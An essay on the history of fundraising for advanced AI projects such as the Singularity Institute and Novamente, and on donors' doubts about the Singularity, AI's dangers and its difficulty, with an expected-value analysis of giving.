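# Why prospective donors declined to fund advanced AI: doubts about the Singularity, fear of harm, and difficulty

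## Who asked donors for money, and for what

From the late 1990s onward, a few people in the United States asked private donors to fund work on artificial intelligence that would match or exceed human beings. For years they raised very little. Three reasons recur in accounts of the refusals. Some prospective donors doubted that machines smarter than humans would bring the upheaval the fundraisers predicted, some expected the machines to do harm, and some thought them too hard to build.

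The people who asked donors for money used several specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do, while "narrow" AI does one job. Advanced AI here means AGI and anything more capable. The Singularity is a predicted point at which AI beyond human ability transforms the world faster than people can foresee or follow. Its proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which each version of AI builds a better one, more quickly each time. Friendly AI was one group's name for advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for people.

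Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, a bulletin for supporters, defined "Singularity" less dramatically, as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and listed brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and computer emulation of scanned brains as ways to get there besides AI. Someone can accept that smarter-than-human intelligence will exist one day without believing that it will quickly remake the world, so a donor who "doubted the Singularity" could have been doubting either claim.

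Fundraisers also asked for money either to create advanced AI (a "building request") or to make it safe, whoever builds it (a "safety request"). A donor who thinks AGI is impossible has no reason to grant either. A donor who thinks AGI is possible and dangerous has a reason to refuse a building request and perhaps a reason to grant a safety request. The same people often made both requests, sometimes in the same letter.

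### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking for money before he had an organisation. In March 1999, aged 19, he wrote to a mailing list of Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. *NOW: What needs doing* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a foundation to turn his own AI design into working code. "A few $M in seed money" would pay for Yudkowsky and perhaps some colleagues to finish the design, for someone to ask Silicon Valley's very rich for more, and for a website to recruit programmers on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He asked only for money to build AI and did not mention safety.

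Brown (1999), in *RE: What needs doing*, replied that funding was "obviously going to be pretty tough". Yudkowsky had also invited wealthy readers to post anonymously what they would fund and roughly how much they would commit. Another subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, answered that he had tried the same thing almost three years earlier and received no response. He added that the list's talk of AI timetables looked as detached from reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, conceded Burkhead's point about money but rejected the rest.

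Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, whose title uses the name the Institute took in January 2013. The Atkinses supplied the money. In 2001 the Institute gained charity status and began accepting donations by cheque, credit card and PayPal. Its long-term purpose, according to its announcement, which survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI beyond human level. The staff were also starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. Donations therefore funded both efforts from the beginning, with building AI as the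 goal.

The balance then shifted, though it is hard to say exactly when. Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) places his change of mind in late 2002, when he looked back at his old designs, saw what they would have done if anyone had run them, and decided that he had to stop. He wrote that stopping hurt his credibility, because lay audiences and other AGI researchers give some credit to a person who claims to be ready to write code and to lack only the funding, but very little to one who admits to not being ready.

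The Institute's public plans changed more slowly than its founder's account suggests. In the bulletin of May 2004, Emerson still promised "the world's first artificial general intelligence" and was recruiting programmers for it, with two team members confirmed. But the Institute had added a condition that it would start no project with a major potential for existential risk (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) until it had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. The theory of Friendliness therefore had to come first, and donations in 2004 were for that theory. The same bulletin gave two reasons for working on AI. Speeding up AI would hasten the Singularity, and making the AI Friendly would protect it. A donor reading the bulletin in 2004 would have had trouble telling which of these aims the money was for.

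The official mission statements changed just as gradually. Through 2006 the mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. From 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community around it, and improve humanity's odds of surviving future technology generally. But the Institute never entirely gave up the aim of building such an AI. When GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, interviewed the Institute in February 2011, the Institute described its work as groundwork for building a Friendly AI, a project that might eventually cost several million dollars a year. The 2013 mission statement still included the option of building one "as necessary".

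### Novamente, AGIRI and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel's request was simpler, since he consistently said he wanted to build AGI. A small business supported work on his design, Novamente, by selling narrow-AI consulting. The project also had a nonprofit arm, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), which Goertzel said had not been very active.

On 21 December 2004 Goertzel's colleague David Hart announced a drive to raise $80,000 for AGIRI. The money was meant to fund work on a version of Novamente that, by the end of 2005, would control a body in a simulated world and interact with other agents there, both in language and "physically". Hart expected that success would put AGIRI in a position to raise larger sums for research, and might also interest robotics firms.

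Goertzel (2004) forwarded the announcement the next day in *Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted* and explained why he was asking for donations. Paying for AGI out of consulting revenue was far too slow, and he had not been able to secure significant research funding "because of the radical nature of the project". He planned to get the system doing something exciting enough to make raising money easy, and then hire a full-time team to finish the work. But the demonstration meant to persuade funders also needed funding, so the first donors had to give without seeing it.

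Goertzel and the Institute also worked together. He became its director of research in September 2007, and in July 2008 the Institute and the Novamente company backed the launch of OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. Google's Summer of Code programme paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer. For a couple of years, the Institute supported an open attempt to build AGI while its best-known researcher argued that nobody should build one until they could show that it was safe.

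### The sums

In late 2002, the survival of the Institute's main research effort depended on roughly one junior salary, whereas three years earlier Yudkowsky had been asking for a few million dollars. The Atkinses had been paying him a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and letting him live rent-free on property they owned. They stopped in November 2002, citing their own finances and stressing that they had not changed their minds about the Institute. *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002) put the cost of replacing the whole package at about $32,000 a year. An earlier donor had covered four months as a stopgap. After that Yudkowsky would live on savings, then look for a job that left him some energy for the work, which he said he would count as a failure.

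The Institute was still raising little money in 2004. In May it was looking for major donors to match gifts of up to $10,000, all of it for what Emerson called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, and the first pledge was for $2,000. The bulletin also thanked the nine donors from March and April by name and amount, apart from one who stayed anonymous. Edwin Evans had given $7,000, about three quarters of the total. Five people gave monthly, for a combined $280 a month.

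Larger gifts began after 2005, and by the end of the decade the Institute could run a much bigger fundraiser. From December 2010 to January 2011, Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, matched donations dollar for dollar up to $125,000. Anissimov's appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), reads as a safety request. He wrote that an intelligence explosion could transform the world "for better or for worse", and that donors could help bring about the better version by paying for research, public education and the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI reported that donors gave the full amount, which the match brought to $250,000. In summer 2011 the Institute offered the same terms with a longer list of backers, in MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). Donors reached the target two days early, according to *2011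 summer matching challenge success*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

Much of the early money in the first challenge seems to have come from readers of LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky had set up in 2009. When a copy of the appeal went up there, readers began posting what they had given. One gave $2,700, the entire balance of a bank account. Another wrote a cheque for $13,200, a student gave $100, and a reader in India gave $500 and remarked that it pinched in rupees. One donor compared the thread with the fundraiser's public counter and estimated that commenters had given about $6,700 of the first $8,500. These donors had been reading Yudkowsky's arguments for a year or two, so their gifts are weak evidence of how strangers responded to the same arguments.

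### Where Yudkowsky thought the money would come from

In 1996, well before Yudkowsky needed the money himself, someone on the Extropians' list suggested raising funds at Star Trek conventions. Yudkowsky (1996) opposed the idea in *Plan in Advance*. He argued that a serious push for the Singularity should run on venture capital if it had short-term commercial prospects, and on the fortune of a single rich backer if it was purely long-term or too dangerous for venture capital. Anything else, he wrote, was "just *asking* to become a cult". He expected someone with major money to come along sooner or later, so he wanted the list's members to prepare finished action plans for every level of funding from $100,000 to $10 billion, a register of relevant researchers with their salaries and what extra money would do for them, and a directory of venture capitalists noting how generous and how controlling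 each one was.

The worry about looking like a cult was reasonable, given what Burkhead wrote three years later. But the Institute did much of what Yudkowsky had warned against. It took $10 a month from enthusiasts because the single rich backer was slow to arrive and the Atkinses' money ran out.

The 2002 appeal has his fullest account of why foundations would not fill the gap. Most big foundations, he wrote, define their interests too narrowly to include a "maverick, category-defying" project. Their funding cycles are so long that no money would arrive for many months, and they are run by committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought small foundations controlled by one or two founders were more likely to give, since they could decide quickly without answering to anyone, and that individuals were likelier still. He asked readers not to suggest donors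 like the Ford Foundation or Bill Gates.

None of these three obstacles concerns the Singularity, the danger of AI or the difficulty of building it. A committee member could find the argument convincing and still vote no for fear of how colleagues would react. Yudkowsky named no foundation that had refused him. He was predicting how foundations would behave, mostly without having asked them.

Hal Finney, a fellow subscriber, replied the same day with a different diagnosis. Finney (2002), in *Re: Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, said that potential funders would want to see a list of what Yudkowsky had accomplished in the past year or two, compared with his earlier goals, and a list of goals for the next one to two years. Finney also advised him to get a degree. Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, answered that credentials had not helped Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology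 advocate, whose critics kept mocking him after he earned a doctorate. Yudkowsky said that if he spent four or eight years getting a degree, the sceptics would then ask for experimental proof, which only a working AI could provide.

That may be right about determined sceptics, but it does not cover the reader who is merely unsure, the case Paatsch (2002) had in mind in *Re: The nature of academia*. A reviewer who does not follow a proposal looks at the applicant's academic qualifications for reassurance that passing it to a superior will not be embarrassing. Paatsch and Yudkowsky were describing the same fear of looking foolish, but Paatsch thought an applicant could do something about it. Finney's first suggestion, the list of accomplishments, did not require a doctorate, and Yudkowsky's reply did not address it.

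### How the donors' objections are known

Donors' reasons for declining are known mostly at second hand, because the people who asked for money wrote a great deal on public mailing lists that still exist, while those who declined usually just didn't send any. Burkhead's "no response" is a typical record of a refusal.

No survey of people who declined these appeals has turned up, nor has any count of how many people the advocates approached. The available records are about donors. After the first matching challenge, the Institute planned a web page where donors could explain why they had given, but no equivalent for people who had declined. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's study of the Institute's tax returns from 2002 to 2009, could identify large contributors and the amounts they gave, but not people who gave nothing. The prospective donor had expected a broad base of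 small donations but found that the Institute relied heavily on a few large ones. Even this unusually careful outsider had pledged a gift before starting the study and decided by the end to give more.

Sceptics who wrote down their doubts were often not clearly donors. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the same lists, described a "standard disagreement" with Yudkowsky over how hard a seed AI would be to make (Sandberg 2002, *Re: The nature of academia*). Yet the Institute's 2004 bulletin carried a statement from Sandberg praising its research as a bold attempt at an important problem. Evidently a person could hold one of the three objections and still want the work to continue. Other doubters spoke for donors who may not have existed. *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2004) quotes a December 2004 message in which Justin Corwin remarked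 that people were using "hypothetical investors" to ask what AI was good for and how the research would deliver it.

The main exception is GiveWell (2010), in which a reviewer who took the risks of AI seriously wrote that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. The reviewer objected to the organisation asking for money, an objection the askers had little reason to volunteer. Goertzel attributed his lack of funding to how radical his project was, and Yudkowsky expected foundations to be timid. Either could have been right, but a funder who had considered Novamente and declined to fund it might have given a less flattering explanation. No such funder seems to have left one in writing.

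## The argument for giving and the three points where donors rejected it

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, posed a puzzle about how to do the most good with a billion dollars in cash that must all be spent within five years. Yudkowsky answered in April 2000 with *The Brin/Kelly challenge*, which is probably the clearest early case for treating advanced AI as a charitable cause. He said he was not writing to ask for money for the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, but later appeals relied on much the same reasoning.

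### A billion dollars for a smarter thinker

Yudkowsky began by criticizing ordinary charity. He argued that ten million dollars given to a popular cause changes very little, because so many forces are already pushing in different directions, and that food sent to a famine ends up with the dictators who caused it. He called such efforts "saturated", meaning that even huge ones get modest results because people are already doing everything that can be done.

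He wrote that a project could do better only with far more money or intelligence than anyone had tried before. He preferred intelligence, and ideas over goods, because ideas spread easily. Handing food parcels to a billion people would take a million helpers, while one laboratory can invent something a billion people use. He offered eight sample projects, including independent institutes to certify what students know, brain scans to train people not to deceive themselves, and a venture fund open to anyone with five dollars.

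Given $10 million, though, he would put AI ahead of all eight. He argued that humanity's failure to solve a problem in ten thousand years is little evidence that a smarter mind would fail, just as a thousand children may fail at something an adult finds easy. With the full billion, he would spend as much as he usefully could on his own AI design, then on a Singularity Institute, and he still expected to have money left for other projects. He was also in a hurry, because he doubted that human intelligence alone could handle the destructive uses of other technologies he saw coming.

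Parts of the argument are weak. The claim about saturation has no figures to support it, and it is hard to reconcile with the eradication of smallpox two decades earlier, which health workers achieved largely by getting a known vaccine to the right people. The famine example also doesn't fit well with the one about the children. If the obstacle is a dictator who takes the food, it isn't obvious that the relief effort failed for lack of intelligence. A sufficiently capable AI might find a way around the dictator, but a donor could reasonably be alarmed by an AI that can overpower governments.

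Yudkowsky did not discuss that worry in the essay. He called smarter-than-human intelligence "a great good" and placed the danger in other technologies.

### Finding the funders

Three months earlier, on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky had announced a much longer document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), on how to bring about the Singularity and fund it. In it he called nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He thought AI had to arrive first, so he set a target of 2010 and said 2005 would be better.

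He estimated that an institute could pay for one or two software projects with $100,000 to $1 million, and for full development teams and professional writers with about $10 million. With $100 million to $1 billion or more, he claimed, it "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He admitted that even the orders of magnitude were guesses, which makes the "definitely" hard to take seriously.

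He ruled out venture capital because he did not think an investor would accept a project that aimed to end the human condition and treated profit as a pleasant side effect. He thought foundations might be the best source of money at the start, though he had dropped that view by the time of his 2002 appeal. Foundations would fund only projects that fitted their charters, so as a last resort he was prepared to pitch them an AI that taught children mathematics. For the long run he was counting on rich individuals in Silicon Valley, and ideally on one donor "wealthy enough that we simply don't have to worry".

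He listed two methods for winning such people over, publicity and persuasion in private interviews. Elsewhere in the same document, however, he decided that approaching them directly would not work, because most of them had stopped taking unsolicited calls. They would have to read an article about the Singularity and get in touch themselves. He estimated that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one helpful supporter.

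Yudkowsky's plan was a way of finding people who already half agreed. He wrote it for readers who knew what a Singularity was and why it was desirable, and spent far more effort on reaching sympathisers than on answering rich sceptics.

The plan would have given a donor who feared AI more reason to worry, because the people paying for the AI would have had little say over its goals. Yudkowsky described a "nightmare scenario" in which the AI is almost ready to run and the board consists of funders who liked the sound of the Singularity but never got used to the idea. They lose their nerve, or they start demanding built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. To prevent this, he wanted the engineers to control the AI's design and to be free to leave with the code and start again elsewhere. A later note at the top of the plan describes much of it as obsolete after July 2000, but for technical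 and organisational reasons, as he had not yet changed his mind about safety.

### The argument as arithmetic

Yudkowsky did not put a formula in either text, but his argument implies one:

**V = b × s × d × v**

V is the expected value of a gift. b is the chance that people can build advanced AI within the period the donor cares about, and s is the chance that a Singularity follows if they do. d is the change the gift makes to the odds of a good outcome, and v is the value at stake, which could be the number of lives that depend on the outcome.

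The physicist Michael Nielsen broke up the first half of this calculation in a similar way in his essay *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* According to *What should a reasonable person believe*, a LessWrong post about the essay, he multiplied three probabilities: that people will build computers of at least human intelligence within about a century, that those computers will rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and that this will transform the world beyond recognition. The first probability corresponds to b, and the other two together make up s. He warned that anyone who gives a very high or very low probability is implicitly claiming to understand the subject well, when even the leading experts do not.

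Nielsen was estimating how likely a Singularity is. A donor also needs to know whether a gift could influence it, because even a Singularity that was certain to happen would be no reason to give if no gift could affect it.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. Suppose advanced AI has a 50% chance of being feasible and a 20% chance of leading to a Singularity if it is. Suppose the gift improves the odds of a good outcome by one in a hundred million, and 7 billion lives are at stake. Then:

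0.5 × 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ × 7,000,000,000 = 7 lives

If the same money would save one life through a health charity, the AI gift looks seven times better, even though the donor thinks there is a 90% chance that no Singularity will happen. The argument is attractive because the stakes are so large that the gift can look better than the alternative even when the other numbers are quite discouraging.

Each objection changes one number in the calculation. A donor who doubts the Singularity and sets s at 0.02 gets 0.7 of a life, which is less than the health charity's result. A donor who thinks AI is too hard and sets b at 0.05 also gets 0.7. Lowering s or b can reduce the result to zero but not below it. A donor who expects the gift to make a bad outcome more likely sets d below zero and gets minus 7 lives.

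The three objections therefore need different answers, and answering one can strengthen another. If an advocate persuades the fearful donor that advanced AI is certainly feasible, b rises from 0.5 to 1 and the expected loss doubles to 14 lives.

### Building requests and safety requests

A gift to build advanced AI is useful only if the team it funds makes progress, while a gift for safety research can be useful if anyone does, including a rival or a later generation. So the same objection can be enough to reject a request for the first but only slightly weaken the case for the second.

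| Objection | Effect on the formula | Request for money to build advanced AI | Request for money to make it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Singularity will follow | s shrinks | The gift may still produce useful software, but not a transformed world | Less valuable, since people would have more time to notice and fix mistakes |
| Advanced AI will do harm | d turns negative for building | The gift makes things worse | A reason to give, unless the safety work also speeds up building |
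| Advanced AI is too hard to build | b shrinks | Futile, since the team will not finish | Less urgent, since somebody may succeed later |

The "unless" in the harm row mattered a lot in practice, because the Singularity Institute (SIAI) was raising money for both purposes. One donor described the problem in a 2010 comment on Alexander Kruel's *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010). This donor had supplied more than 3% of the Institute's operating costs for the year, and thought that giving to it contributed somewhat to unfriendly AI but more to Friendly AI. On that view, d is the difference between two effects that are both very hard to measure, and someone with slightly different guesses about each could conclude that the same gift did harm. The donor also considered it very likely that the Institute would fail completely, but gave anyway because no other group seemed to come close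 to it.

People who called advanced AI too hard more often meant that it was a long way off than that it was impossible, which would put b at zero. If it is a long way off, a safety donor has to decide whether early work will still be useful when it arrives. If the research takes decades, waiting could leave too little time to finish it, but starting too soon risks spending the money on the wrong designs.

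### Holding all three objections at once

Some of these objections contradict each other if they are held with certainty. Someone who is sure that nobody can ever build advanced AI has no reason to fear harm from it. Someone who is sure that no Singularity can happen has no reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but might still worry about AI weapons or lost jobs. Doubt about the Singularity is compatible with the belief that advanced AI is too difficult to build, since the Singularity depends on building it.

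Most people aren't certain, though, and a donor can hold all three views as probabilities without contradiction. In another invented example, a donor sees a 10% chance that advanced AI is feasible and a 20% chance that a Singularity would follow, and believes that a gift for building it would worsen the odds by one in a hundred million. The gift's expected value is then minus 1.4 lives. This donor thinks the money will very probably achieve nothing, and will do damage if it achieves anything, which is a coherent reason to refuse. If a safety gift would improve the odds by the same amount, the same donor should value it at plus 1.4 lives and compare it with other charities on that basis.

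The three objections are grouped here from complaints that different people recorded separately. No page from AGIRI, Novamente or the Singularity Institute seems to list all three together as donors' reasons for declining. In 2004 Goertzel listed the main criticisms from readers of his draft book on Novamente, and all of them concerned whether the design would work. He said he was only really interested in complaints from people who believed that some AGI design was possible, so the list left out anyone who thought the whole project hopeless. His *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, written years later, has separate questions about funding, whether AGI would destroy the world and whether a Singularity would arrive, but it does not connect them with anyone's refusal to give.

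The closest thing to a single text on this argument is a blog post, *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010), and the comments below it. Goertzel estimated the cost of building an "AGI toddler", a program with roughly the general abilities of a small child. He wanted 33 people at about $130,000 each a year. With hardware and an office, the total came to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought $10 million might be enough in a cheaper country.

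Goertzel had talked to a decent number of people rich enough to fund the project. Many of them respected it, he wrote, and would have funded it if they had been confident enough that it would succeed. But when they asked the AI expert at their local university, they were likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Even Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the Singularity, gave a date of 2029, so Goertzel joked that investors would start worrying about it around 2025. His own evidence was a 900-page book that he did not expect any potential donor to read. As in 2004, he pinned his hopes on a spectacular demonstration, which he now called an "AGI Sputnik".

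All of that is about difficulty, but the objection about harm came from Goertzel's readers. One anonymous commenter was "quite glad" that he lacked funding, arguing that nobody had yet solved the problem of Friendly AI and that his project would bring the end of the world a little closer. Goertzel complained later in the comments that most of them were about the risk that he would blow up the world if funded. He had written the post to show that AGI was closer and cheaper than people thought, which was bad news to readers who already feared it.

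### Kruel asks for the numbers

In 2010, Kruel complained that nobody had shown how they arrived at their probabilities. He wrote that he could follow many of the individual arguments on LessWrong but could not judge estimates that depended on other estimates, and he wanted to see the data behind them. He compared the whole structure to a castle in the air, which might be perfectly consistent and still be fiction. He objected that people were giving considerable sums without any peer review or outside examination. He also wondered why well-informed people such as Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Kurzweil weren't putting everything they had into warning the world or supporting the Institute.

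In a long reply, Yudkowsky wrote that donors should discount each possible benefit by the probability that the claims behind it are true, then give everything to the charity with the highest expected benefit per extra dollar. If they find the claims hard to judge, they should include that difficulty in the probability, he argued, and he wrote that "suspending judgment is not a realistic policy." On outside review, he said that scientists gain no prestige from working through very long arguments by people they have never heard of. For evidence, he referred Kruel to his own debate with Hanson about how fast AI might improve itself, and to other long series of posts, and said Kruel had not read enough to judge.

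This procedure is sound, but it requires probabilities, and Yudkowsky did not supply any. Kruel responded, "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" He said that if someone told him a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he would want to know where the 75% came from, and a chain of good arguments would not be enough.

Another commenter objected that Kruel was asking for evidence nobody could have, since nobody would run an experiment that might destroy the world. That is a fair point about experiments, but it doesn't explain why supporters couldn't write down their estimates. Rough figures for b, s and d would have let readers see which one they disagreed with. Without them, sceptics could only accept or reject the conclusion, and supporters usually told those who rejected it to read more.

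Kruel mentioned in the thread that he donated to the Institute himself, and he accepted the reasoning for giving to one charity at a time. He wrote that if you have a hundred babies and food for ten, you feed ten. But he questioned whether the need the Institute described was real.

### Pascal's Mugging and the value of a vote

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made a more specific complaint in August 2010 in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). A reader named Paul Crowley had asked him about total utility, the sum of all well-being, including that of people not yet born. Crowley suggested that, for anyone who cares about total utility, even the most efficient charity for people alive today could hardly match one that made a relatively small cut in existential risk. Another reader, Robert Daoust, preferred to help people alive today because the benefits to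 them are actual, while risks are only possibilities. Crowley and Daoust disagreed about v, and a donor who sided with Daoust could refuse to give without holding any of the three objections.

Karnofsky placed himself somewhere between the two. He agreed with Crowley's statement taken literally, and he thought a project that cut the chance of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of money. But he had discussed many proposals for directly reducing existential risk and was not convinced that any of them would have more than a negligible effect. He was also bothered that the arguments would sound equally good almost regardless of the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved. He preferred projects with results in the short or medium term, because people can use those results to correct mistakes.

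Karnofsky called the danger "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward in return. You don't believe the stranger, but if the reward is big enough, even a minuscule chance that the promise is honest seems to make handing over the wallet a good bet. Most people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. Karnofsky suspected that existential-risk charities were asking for money on similar grounds.

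Nick Beckstead, then a graduate student in philosophy, replied that small probabilities don't make something a mugging. In some swing states, he wrote, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, yet nobody would say that a person who votes in an important election has fallen for a trick. He then imagined a donor with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point, which would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive. Beckstead considered that more important than a good election result. The donor's expected reduction in risk is one in a billion, which he believed a lifetime of effective donations could achieve.

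Beckstead acknowledged that the comparison with voting might fail, since voting works partly because millions of other people also vote, and few people were giving money to reduce existential risk. He also allowed that other uses of the money might do more good, and the arithmetic supports this. One billionth of 7 billion lives is 7 lives. If a lifetime of giving came to $100,000, that would be about $14,000 for each life, and a good health charity could plausibly save lives for less. His figure shows that the gift need not be foolish, but to show that it is the best gift available, an advocate has to claim a larger effect or count the people of future generations.

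Karnofsky answered that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He called it a mugging when he had no real sense of the probability, only a "story someone told me with no serious empirical grounding", and the argument for giving depended entirely on the size of the promised benefit.

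Beckstead suggested using a lower bound. He could not say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he was happy to say the chance was at least one in a thousand. Similarly, a donor who could not put a figure on an existential risk might still be confident that it exceeded some low threshold. Beckstead added that ignoring the risk was also a choice and could turn out to be a big mistake.

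Karnofsky would not grant that the Institute's chance of success exceeded even a very low threshold. The only reason he saw to grant this was that human brains are bad at assigning extremely small probabilities to vague hypotheses. He conceded that someone confident that the chance was above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion.

Beckstead and Karnofsky were talking about different parts of the formula. Beckstead's lower bound works well for b and s, which concern whether something might happen in the world, and Karnofsky had already said in the post that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous. He was doubtful about d, the difference that money for this organisation would make. A lower bound is much harder to defend there, because d can be zero or negative. Another commenter, Ian Turner, had raised the possibility of a negative d two weeks earlier, when he asked what would happen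 if a charity meant to reduce existential risk ended up causing the end of life.

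## The doubt that a Singularity can occur

Many people who expected machines to match human beings one day saw no reason to expect a Singularity afterwards. In the donor's calculation, their doubt lowers s, the chance that a Singularity follows once people have built advanced AI. Doubters and advocates disagreed about whether AI that had reached human level would then improve AI in a runaway process, or whether progress would continue much as before.

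### Three claims under one word

The two sides often argued about different claims, because people used "Singularity" to mean several things. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), cites Yudkowsky's 2007 classification of these claims. "Accelerating change", which Chalmers associates with Ray Kurzweil, is the claim that technology improves ever faster, along trends that forecasters can extrapolate. "Event horizon" is the claim that nobody can predict what happens once smarter-than-human minds exist. It comes from Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who introduced the term "Singularity" in 1983. "Intelligence explosion" is the statistician I. J. Good's claim that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on.

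A sceptic who refutes one of these claims has not refuted the other two. If chips stopped improving, the accelerating trends would end, but an AI might still find better algorithms for existing chips. If forecasters could reliably predict what smarter machines do, an intelligence explosion could still happen, and people would see it coming. If self-improvement stopped after a few rounds, the resulting machines might still be intelligent enough to make the future unpredictable.

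In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to define "Singularity" by getting the Extropians' mailing list to discuss only the version held by Vinge, who had made the word popular. Vinge joined in and reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than earlier ones. Hanson gave up, because as far as he could tell Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhumans did. Vinge also thought the doubters had a decent chance of being right. He ranked a very sudden Singularity as the most likely outcome and no Singularity as the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software.

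The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who had friends in the Singularity movement, did not think unpredictability made the Singularity special. If being unpredictable makes something a singularity, he wrote, the stock market is a rolling singularity, and so is most of the weather. A reader answered that people can predict the broad outlines of both fairly well, whereas nobody could say whether there would be any humans after a Singularity. The reader has a point, but it doesn't help a fundraiser much, because if nobody can predict anything about an event, nobody can predict how a donation would affect it.

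The claim of an intelligence explosion mattered most to donors because the Singularity Institute based its case on it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from Good's paper and described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. A flaw in Kurzweil's graphs was therefore not enough reason for a donor to turn the Institute down. Goertzel's request depended less on these claims, since an AI with the abilities of a small child would be useful even if it never improved itself.

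### Growth that bends

Szabo accepted that computers help to improve computers, as they had since the first compilers and circuit-design software. But he argued that such growth looks exponential only "for a time". Computing needs particles, and a civilisation can't spread faster than light, so the volume of space it can draw on grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually outgrows any cube, so unless someone discovers new physics, every curve of this kind must flatten into an S.

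This is correct and rules out infinite growth, but it gives little indication of when growth will start to flatten. The reader who had answered Szabo about the stock market also cited the physicist Seth Lloyd, who had calculated that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A laptop at the time of Lloyd's calculation performed roughly 10¹⁰. Closing that gap would take about 135 doublings, or 270 years at one doubling every two years. A limit that high would not prevent a machine from far surpassing people before reaching it.

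Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI, gave much the same reply in 2007 in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, a list for people who kept meeting the same doubts. He wrote that an intelligence explosion requires only minds smarter than human ones, not infinite growth. This answers the objection from physics, but growth can also slow for more ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of data or good ideas, and Sotala's reply doesn't show that those limits are far away too.

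While growth is still in its early stages, it is hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential. A hypothetical quantity that starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and can never exceed 1,000 reaches 31 after five years, while an unlimited exponential reaches 32. After ten years the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768. A graph of the first five years would not reveal the ceiling. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, considered an S-curve unlikely because no flattening was visible so far. Anthropic seems to have overlooked that an S-curve shows no visible flattening early on either. The lack of flattening mainly shows that the ceiling isn't very close.

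Szabo had a better argument, which gets less attention because it is less dramatic. He had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a program, keep the ones that do best and repeat. Such methods can learn about the world only as well as people can simulate it. By his count, John Koza had spent about 20 years evolving programs and had produced about 20 useful inventions, mostly electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo wrote that using the method to improve itself was useless, because the only way to find out whether a new version learns better is to run it. He concluded that improvement would be steady rather than runaway, and faster in areas people can simulate. A lab can run short of time and computing power for experiments long before the supply of particles limits it.

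### Graphs, scales and religion

Other doubters said that extending a graph proves nothing. Sotala conceded that nobody could be certain, then cited more trends: faster processors, better brain scans, and a team that had simulated one second of activity in something as complex as half a mouse brain. This reply uses extrapolation to defend extrapolation, and it answers a different question, because those trends bear on whether people will build human-level AI, not on what that AI would do next.

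In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky extrapolated from the growth in computing speed. He argued that if speed doubles every two years with human designers, it will double faster once AIs do the designing, because the AIs run on the faster chips. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, then three. He expected a Singularity by 2021. The argument assumes that only the designers' thinking time limits chip progress, but building factories also takes time. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete.

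A subtler doubt is that intelligence is not a single scale, so "smarter than human" has no clear meaning. Szabo observed that mental arithmetic was a main sign of intelligence at the start of the 20th century. Machines took over that task, then bookkeeping, then typesetting, and each ability had its own burst of growth while "intelligence in general" had none. He expected specialised machines to easily beat any general one in the marketplace. Sotala granted that a pocket calculator is already superhuman at multiplication, but argued that no manager would hire one and train it as an accountant. People can therefore still speak of rough human equivalence, he wrote, just as they speak of adult-level intelligence although no two adults have the same abilities.

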